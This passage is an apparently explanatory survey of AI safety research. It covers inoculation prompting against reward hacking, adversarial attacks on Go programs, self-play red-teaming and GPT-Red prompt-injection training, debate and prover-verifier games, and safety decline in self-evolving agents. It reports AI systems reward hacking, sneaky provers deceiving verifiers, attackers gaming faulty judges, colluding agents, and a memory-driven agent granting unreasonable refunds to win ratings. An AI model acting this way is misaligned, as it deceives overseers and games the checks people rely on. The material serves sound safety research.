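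*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) investigates the same question and reports that misalignment clearly increased at about the time models began to reward hack. There was no such increase in training runs where the model never learned to hack. Further training alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, although the runs in which the model learned to hack may have differed in other ways.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that they explicitly request or permit the unwanted behaviour. A model rewarded for cheating under ordinary instructions may learn to disregard what people want, but it need not learn this if the instructions permit the cheating. After training, developers remove the permission. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that had never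 learned to hack.

The researchers also tried to teach the model the same thing by training it on artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when questioned and largely maintained it in debates and under adversarial prompting, but the misbehaviour still spread. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how it will generalise from a reward.

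Researchers have also tested inoculation outside reinforcement learning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation reduced the learning of unwanted behaviour in four settings, with little loss of useful skills. Prompts worked best when they strongly produced the behaviour before training. A companion paper with the same title (2025) reports that adding one instruction limited the side effects of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

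*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that statements resembling the training prompt can trigger misalignment after training, even when they mean the opposite. The model may therefore still have the unwanted behaviour, and a safety test that never uses similar wording could miss it.

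## Attackers trained against the winners, and what they show about robustness

A win rate in self-play measures a program only against opponents from its own training run. If none of them ever used a certain strategy, the program has had no practice against it. It could beat each of its last 1,000 versions in 99% of games and still lose every game to an opponent that plays unlike any of them. Safety tests have a similar limit, because they can miss a behaviour that their prompts never bring out.

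In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent wins against it than against an equilibrium strategy. Nobody can calculate this for Go, but researchers can train an attacker against a finished program, and the attacker's results set a lower limit on the program's exploitability.

### An attacker trained against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained the attacker much as KataGo had been trained, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

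An attacker that starts from random weights almost always loses to KataGo, so it has difficulty learning anything. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker first against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search more deeply.

The attack first succeeded by exploiting a quirk of the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules gave KataGo no points for an area that still contained the attacker's stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games against its network playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

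When they repeated the training against this patched version, they found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also worked without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
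|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player. Deeper search helps against attackers, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The attacker beats KataGo but plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat the attacker. Such a cycle between players of very different general skill can't occur in the layered game of Czarnecki and colleagues.

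The attack took 2,223 GPU-days of computation, which was about 14% of what was used to train KataGo but more than four times what KataGo's original training run needed to overtake ELF OpenGo. Once someone has found a weakness, though, others can exploit it with far less computation. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

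Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs trained by self-play. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost none. People have since used the strategy to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. Go players, many of them professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found the weakness before.

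### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the same version when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

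Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this fix and two further defences. In one of these, iterated adversarial training, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

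The other defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe that fails on large rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program played at the level of top professionals.

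The table shows how attackers trained against each defence performed. "Refined" attackers continued training from an earlier ring attacker, while "new" attackers started from a version that had not yet learned the ring attack.

| Defended program | Attacker | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | refined | 4,096 | 65% |
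| KataGo, May 2024 | refined | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | refined | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | new | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | new | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | refined | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the refined attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's search increased to 65,536 simulations. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, and even after 1,401 GPU-days of training, the new attacker hardly ever won when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. But a developer who tested KataGo only against the earlier attackers would have thought it far safer than it was.

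Most of the successful attacks varied the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, so KataGo seems to have learned defences against particular versions without learning the general idea. The 91% attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and KataGo then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and a newer ring attack to the training in February 2024. The May 2024 version still lost 56% of games to another ring attacker.

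The vision transformer's losses show that convolution alone doesn't cause the weakness. The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 simulations even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues' summary, this network was more robust than an ordinary convolutional network but still vulnerable.

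Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same habits gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions. That would explain why so many programs share the weakness, but they didn't test it by training a comparable program another way. They suggest trying PSRO, which trains against a mixture of past policies. They also want ways of finding attacks that take less computation, since training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences. A league like AlphaStar's, with players that look for weaknesses, might also help, but only with the weaknesses those players find.

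### Self-RedTeam: one model attacks and defends

The rules of Go decide every game correctly, so KataGo's weakness came entirely from opponents it never faced in training. A language model that practises resisting harmful requests can have the same problem. It also needs a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can be wrong.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make it harder to handle correctly. The defender then answers the rewritten request. Each role can reason before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning.

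A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones, and it loses the same amounts when it fails. The attacker receives the opposite. If both rewards have a size of 1, the totals are:

| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
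|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | +2 | −2 |
| harmful | harmless reply, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| harmful | harmful reply | −2 | +2 |
| harmless | harmless reply | +2 | −2 |
| harmless | refusal | 0 | 0 |
| harmless | harmful reply | 0 | 0 |

The training includes harmless requests so that the defender doesn't refuse everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, and both roles earn a reward for using the required format.

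Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simpler version of the game. They assume that a plain refusal always earns exactly zero, that a harmful answer earns less than zero, and that both players have reached a Nash equilibrium. The defender could refuse everything, so its equilibrium reward can't be below zero. If any prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the defender's reward below zero, so no such prompt can exist.

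The proof is sound, but it defines "safe" only as getting a reward of at least zero from the judge. For a defender that varies its answers, the argument limits only the average reward for each prompt, so many good answers could offset an occasional harmful one. Training also uses different rewards from the proof. In the table, a harmful reply to a request that the judge considers harmless earns zero, the same as a needless refusal. The theorem applies at exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to reach in practice, so it doesn't certify any trained model.

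### What Self-RedTeam gained and what it cost

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, how often it answered harmless requests that looked suspicious, and its win rate against GPT-4o on open-ended requests in AlpacaEval.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
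|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

These are large improvements, but even the safest model gave a harmful answer to about one in five of these requests. The paper's claim of reductions of up to 95% applies to easier tests. On one set of undisguised harmful requests, for instance, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

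Part of the improvement came from safety training that didn't require self-play. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, its rate of harmful answers fell from 74.2% to 50.5%, compared with 37.2% after self-play. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became repetitive, using a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

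Self-play guided only by the reward reduced the same Qwen model's rate of harmful answers further, to 27.2%, but it also made the model worse at ordinary conversation, lowering its AlpacaEval score from 36.9% to 21.0%. The rewards measured harm and refusal but not answer quality. Liu and colleagues restored the score by also training the model on answers written by its original version, though this reversed some of the safety gain. They knew to do this only because they had measured conversation separately and noticed the decline.

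Attacks that adapt to the model's answers are a harder test than fixed requests. Liu and colleagues had the most success with a method that plans an attack over several turns of conversation. It succeeded 76% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 66% of the time after Self-RedTeam training. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

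*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) introduces AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender as separate models, and compares it with Self-RedTeam. An established adaptive attack succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original Qwen model, 37.2% against the Self-RedTeam version, and 7.2% against the AdvGame version. With another type of attack, the two methods were about equal, at 23.4% for Self-RedTeam and 25.3% for AdvGame. The comparison comes from AdvGame's developers, so an independent test would be more convincing.

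### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the defender gives a harmful answer and the judge labels it harmless. The defender is rewarded and the attacker is penalized, so the defender learns to repeat the answer and the attacker learns to avoid requests that lead to this error. Making the game zero-sum doesn't correct the error, because neither player gains by pointing it out. If the judge instead labels a harmless answer harmful, the attacker is rewarded and learns to find more requests that cause that mistake.

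Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains depended on the judge. They trained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did slightly better than the original on 8 of 11 safety measures, including some that WildGuard scored. Tests with adaptive attacks also showed improvements, and those used still other judges. This is good evidence that the defender didn't just learn WildGuard's quirks, although it can't rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

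Later methods also rely on judges. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), one model again plays both attacker and defender, and an outside language model scores each answer from 1 for a proper refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance with a forbidden request. The attacker earns reward for high scores and the defender for low ones.

*MAGIC* (2026) keeps the attacker and defender separate and trains each while the other stays fixed. It first trains the attacker on examples, because an ordinary model is a poor attacker at first. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains its attacker in advance, to prevent the defender from dominating. Both methods include measures to keep the defender useful. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a method with three roles, describes keeping the defender useful as a continuing difficulty.

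### GPT-Red: many defenders and much more computation

OpenAI has applied the idea on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker mainly to produce prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. They started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red gets a reward if its attack succeeds within set limits. The defenders train at the same time and get a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

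In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. In a smaller controlled experiment, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so they weren't just cycling. Defenders trained by self-play were also more robust than those trained against fixed attackers.

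OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In simulated tasks from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against the finished model. After the researchers corrected one grading error, none of the attacks people had written for that competition worked. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in an especially difficult class, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Many other things changed between those two models, so self-play may not account for all of the improvement.

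The Go results suggest a harder test for GPT-5.6, training a new attacker against the finished model. GPT-Red could send trial attacks to GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo also resisted attackers that had trained against its earlier versions, then lost to ones that trained further against the defended version. The new test would show whether GPT-5.6 holds up better than KataGo did. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness remains far from solved, and hope that stronger attackers and defenders will keep improving each other.

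Programs judge many of these contests, for example by checking whether a secret number appears in the output, but attackers still found mistakes in the programs. In one case, the defender had to avoid certain symbols, and the program treated any answer in Chinese as a violation, so the attacker only had to ask for a reply in Chinese. The researchers use both programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, and they also examine samples themselves.

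### Debate: competition meant to reward the truth

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two copies of a model to argue for different answers to a question, with a human judge rewarding the more convincing one. The debate is supposed to help the judge evaluate answers they couldn't evaluate alone. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so self-play would teach both copies to argue truthfully.

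Suppose the debaters disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, too many for the judge to add up. The debater defending a total must say what each half of the list adds up to. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks a wrong half. They keep halving the disputed part, and after about ten rounds only one number is in dispute, which the judge can look up. With perfect debaters, this kind of argument lets a judge settle questions whose complete proofs would be far too long to read. The method depends on an honest opponent who can find the mistake and a judge who decides the last step correctly.

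The 2018 paper tested a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of digits correctly without debate and 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

Language models later took part in more realistic debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote verified passages from the story, so the judges had some protection against invented evidence.

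Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters by self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. A model judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such benefit, which supports the idea that opposition matters.

The advantage is less clear when the judge has access to the same information as the debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped weak judges answer questions about a text they couldn't see. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

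### Prover-verifier games: training the judge as well

A prover-verifier game trains the judge along with the players. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used one for school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to recognise correct ones. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Each new round trained the verifier on these solutions, including the deceptive ones.

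The verifier could learn from its mistakes because the researchers already knew the right answers. Without those answers, a wrong solution that fooled the verifier would have been treated as correct in its training. The method therefore needs reliable answers to some problems, and its value for harder questions depends on whether the verifier's skill carries over to them.

Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately, because the competition had also made dishonest solutions more convincing.

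## Safety tested again after each round of self-improvement

Researchers give a system the same safety test before and after it improves itself, or at intervals along the way, to investigate whether self-improvement causes weaknesses. Attacking only the finished system can reveal a weakness, but not whether self-improvement caused it. Most of this work concerns self-evolving agents, which are language-model systems that change their own weights, memory, tools or working procedures as they gain experience. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, treats this adaptation as a source of risk in itself, separate from whether any single answer is safe.

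Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined all four kinds of change. They call self-improvement "misevolution" when it leads to unintended or harmful results.

### Four models that wrote their own exercises

To study the effect of changing the weights, Shao and colleagues compared four published models trained with Absolute Zero with the models they started from. In Absolute Zero, a model sets and solves its own programming exercises. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated safe on HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000). For RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malicious software, it shows how often the two coding models refused.

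| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

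Safety fell in all 14 comparisons. Some of the falls were small, such as the 2.7 points the smaller base model lost on HEx-PHI, which amount to eight requests. But SALAD-Bench is so large that an unlucky choice of requests can't explain the falls of 6 to 9 points on it. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller coding model went from 50 refusals to one.

None of these models was very safe to begin with. The two base models had only a modest tendency to avoid harm, because they came straight from pretraining, without the safety training that a chat model receives. But Shao and colleagues found that safety also declined in AgentGen, a 70-billion-parameter chat model trained further on planning tasks in environments that a language model had generated.

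Absolute Zero training was repeated on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, with HarmBench run every ten steps to measure safety. Safety tended to fall as training went on. The published curves are smoothed, which makes the general direction easier to see but could hide a sudden drop.

SEAgent, a model that operates a computer, trains on increasingly difficult tasks set by another part of the system. After this training, it completed 55.3% of 140 risky tasks unsafely, up from 39.5%. Part of this increase may come from greater skill, since an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones. In the code editor VSCode, for example, its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. But greater skill doesn't explain the whole increase, because the agent also stopped refusing harmful instructions it had refused before and clicked on phishing sites it used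 to avoid.

### Harmless exercises and ordinary fine-tuning

Shao and colleagues looked through the exercises and solutions that the 7-billion-parameter coding model had produced during training. They found programming tasks and nothing explicitly harmful, so the model didn't become less safe by imitating bad examples.

They then tested whether self-play was responsible. They collected the exercises the model had solved correctly and used them for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the original model, with no proposer, solver or rewards. The original model scored 70.5% on HarmBench. Self-play lowered the score by 7 points, to 63.5%, while fine-tuning on the same kind of material, without any competition, lowered it by about 18 points, to 52.25%.

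Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to improve at the task is the main cause of the decline in safety, and they cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. One comparison on one model can't establish this, because the two training methods differ in more than the pressure they apply. The comparison does show that safety can decline without competition, since there was only one lineage and no selection, and the whole decline came from training.

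Zhao and colleagues, who developed Absolute Zero, had themselves noticed that a version trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model occasionally wrote disturbing passages of reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". In their published example, the model was designing a difficult exercise and wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The model may have been exaggerating its assignment, since a proposer's job is to write exercises that the solver finds hard. A single passage also doesn't show how often such reasoning occurred, or whether the model would have written the same thing before training.

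### Memory, workflows and tools

An agent can become less safe even when its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, which solves software problems and writes down strategies for later use. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, and collected strategies over three rounds on 50 ordinary problems. Without these strategies in its prompt, it refused 99.4% of RedCode-Gen's requests for malicious code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it wrote working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding the strategies also made the prompt much longer and introduced an instruction to learn from past successes. A control with equally long but unrelated text would help separate these effects from the effect of the strategies' content.

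A second memory test used 40 cases with memories that the researchers wrote by hand. Each case gave a model three successful and three failed experiences, followed by a new request. In one case, the experiences suggested that patients gave higher ratings when a medical agent reassured them. When a user then reported a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the patient to hospital, with the explanation that an emergency mattered more than past ratings. In a run that people also checked, the judge model rated responses unsafe in 14 of the 40 cases for GPT-5 and 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the models responded unsafely without the memories.

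*SEABench* (2026), a later benchmark for self-evolving agents, objects that Shao and colleagues compared safety before and after evolution without tracing particular failures to evolution, so chance or other factors might be responsible. This objection is weaker for the experiment with hand-written memories, because the failures stopped when the memories were removed. But the researchers, not the agent, chose what those memories contained.

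AFlow is a program that searches for the agent workflow, or sequence of steps, that solves the most coding problems. After 20 rounds of this search, the agent's workflow was to generate three answers and choose among them. Its refusals of RedCode-Gen requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to choose detailed answers over refusals, which contain no working code.

If each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the selection step picks a refusal only when all three answers are refusals, the final refusal rate is 0.363³, or about 4.8%. Real answers to the same request aren't independent, but the result is close to the measured 5.6%. Repeated attempts and a preference for complete answers could therefore explain most of the decline, even if the model was as likely to refuse on each attempt as before.

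The evidence on tools doesn't include a comparison between an agent and its earlier self. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could build a tool for a harmless job and then use it where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of these attempts were unsafe. Six models also received 371 copies of public software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code, and the best model refused to turn them into tools only 7.3% of the time. These weaknesses are serious, but agents that had never improved themselves might have them too.

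### How far the repairs worked

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each route. They gave the self-trained model a short round of further training on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. For the other three routes, they only changed the instructions, for instance by telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After evolution | After repair |
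|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (smaller base model) | safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Outside tools (Qwen3, 235 billion) | refusals of malicious projects | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The extra training recovered about 72% of the loss in the self-trained model, or 13 of 18 HarmBench requests. The new instructions recovered only about 28% of the lost refusals for memory and 24% for the workflow. However, they had little effect on ordinary performance, and SE-Agent still solved 60% of a set of ordinary software problems with the memory warning in place. For outside tools, an instruction to check the project's safety helped a lot, although the best model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

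Repairing the weights also used human preference data from outside the loop, so a developer who repeats the repair in every generation gives up some of the independence from human data that makes self-play attractive. Shao and colleagues tested each repair only once, so their results don't show whether the repairs would keep working as the system kept changing.

### Does alignment collapse suddenly?

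Developers have time to notice and respond to a gradual loss of alignment, but a sudden one might happen between two tests. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that experience can push an agent past a point where it abandons its earlier restraint, after which the change reinforces itself. In their experiments, the weights don't change after the initial training, and the agent's past actions and rewards are added to its prompt.

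One experiment gave models mathematics problems and let them choose whether to use a coding tool. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units from the score, and reasoning without it subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool therefore improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or more than 42 on an easy one. The models first received easy problems, where skipping the tool usually gave a higher score, and then hard ones. The table shows how often three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model used the tool on the hard problems.

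| Model | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.2% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on preferred answers | 59.2% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |

Training the models to use the tool raised their starting rates but didn't prevent the decline, which looks more gradual than sudden. Han and colleagues write that the Qwen models dropped most steeply between rounds 2 and 3, but their results show that all three versions had their steepest drop earlier. A fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, started at about 59%, lost about 11 points in the first round and then stayed roughly level. The experiment tested a useful habit rather than a limit meant to protect people.

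The evidence for tipping is stronger in a game about collusion. Eight copies of an 8-billion-parameter model each decided whether to collude. If at least four did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If fewer did, each colluder lost 20%, while the others kept what they had. Training against collusion lowered the share of colluders from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and to 35.7% with another. The agents saw each other's choices and the results after each round, and collusion increased again over three rounds. When the game required six or eight colluders, collusion often fell almost to zero because early attempts failed.

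This is a real tipping point, but the rules of the game create it. Colluding pays when at least three of the other seven agents do it and loses money otherwise. If the agents decided independently with a 35.7% chance of colluding, about 31% of groups would reach the threshold of four in the first round. Agents in those groups would then be encouraged to keep colluding, and colluders in the other groups would be discouraged by their losses. Each published rate is based on only 56 decisions, from seven versions of the game with eight agents each.

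Shao and colleagues observed an abrupt change too. They let a customer-service agent build up its own memories over 100 rounds of simulated conversations and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then began using refunds to earn high ratings. This was one run with ten test questions, but it suggests why memory can change behaviour faster than training does. A single success stored in memory can enter the prompt for every similar request, while one training update usually changes the weights only slightly.

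### Longer runs, and systems that did not decline

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) follows an agent for much longer. The agent, based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, carried out harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps, reusing its experience. The success rate of attacks on it rose from about 52% to just over 55% and stayed there. The paper takes this as proof that the decline in safety wasn't random, but a rise of about three points in a single run is weak evidence for that. If the rise is real, the more informative result may be that it was small and didn't keep growing.

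Restraint did not decline in every system. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to raise it and the rest to lower it. Agents without special training increasingly abandoned their assigned side, while those trained to keep to their roles had a consistently low number of violations. Self-RedTeam, whose rewards directly measured harmful answers, became safer through self-play. Whether a property such as restraint declines therefore depends partly on whether training or selection rewards it.

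Successive models from the same developer can also become less safe and then safer again. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an evolving set of attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks produced harmful content in 19.0% of attempts against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. People at Google designed and trained these models, so the results don't measure the effects of self-improvement. With only three runs per model, the order is also uncertain, although Gemma 3 did worst in every run. But the study shows that comparing only two neighbouring generations can be misleading, since a tester who saw only Gemma 2 and 3 would have predicted a decline and missed the later improvement.

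### From 1% to 40% in 50 generations

A small loss could become serious if it happened in every generation. The June 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that losing 1% of safety per generation adds up to a loss of about 40% after 50. The arithmetic is correct. If each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's safety, the share left after 50 generations is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

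a loss of 39.5%. A system that started with 90% safe answers would end with about 54%.

The calculation assumes that the proportion lost stays the same in every generation, nobody repairs any of the damage, and nobody tests the new versions and rejects the worse ones. Each assumption makes a large difference. If the loss halves in each generation, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, the total never exceeds 2%. If a repair restores 72% of each generation's loss, as the extra training did in Shao and colleagues' single test, the total after 50 generations is about 13%.

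None of the studies described here shows a constant loss over anything like 50 generations. The closest is the repeated testing during 200 steps of Absolute Zero training, where safety fell steadily, but the total fall was probably too small to tell whether the rate of loss was constant or gradually slowing. In the 800-step experiment, the share of attacks that the agent resisted fell from about 48% to 45%. That loss averaged less than 0.01% per step, and it levelled off rather than continuing at a constant rate.

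It also isn't clear what should count as a generation. A training step, a full training run and a new model release involve very different amounts of change, so a rate measured for one can't be applied to another. The 40% figure is best understood as a warning about an unmonitored process, not as a forecast.

### Can a continually learning agent correct a bad reward?

So far, continued learning has mostly appeared as a threat to safety, but *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) expects it to bring great advances. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict in the paper that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience and so surpass human abilities.

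TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes a proposal to base rewards on things that a system can measure, such as costs, exam results, profits or a person's health data. An agent would combine these signals into a reward and change the combination as users responded. For example, if a health assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate recommended too much exercise, the user's complaints would lead it to give more weight to sleep or injuries.

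According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton think an agent that keeps learning in the real world could be safer than one with a fixed reward, because it could recognise unintended consequences and adjust. Learning in the real world would also slow the agent down, because a medical trial, for instance, takes time however intelligent the agent is.

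Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably rely on reinforcement learning, but strongly disagrees that its developers know even roughly how to make it care about people. An agent rewarded for users' approval learns to do whatever earns it, and deceiving or pressuring users may work better than helping them. Correcting the reward after each failure works only while people can see the failure and the agent can't prevent the correction. Byrnes expects this usual way of debugging to fail catastrophically at some point. He adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that future rewards written as code will be easier to exploit than instructions in ordinary language.

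In the discussion below his reply, Byrnes concedes that under continual learning, an agent that tries something unfamiliar learns from the result, so the situation stops being unfamiliar. The exceptions are actions that can't be undone, where the agent learns too late, and situations it deliberately avoids exploring, which it never learns about.

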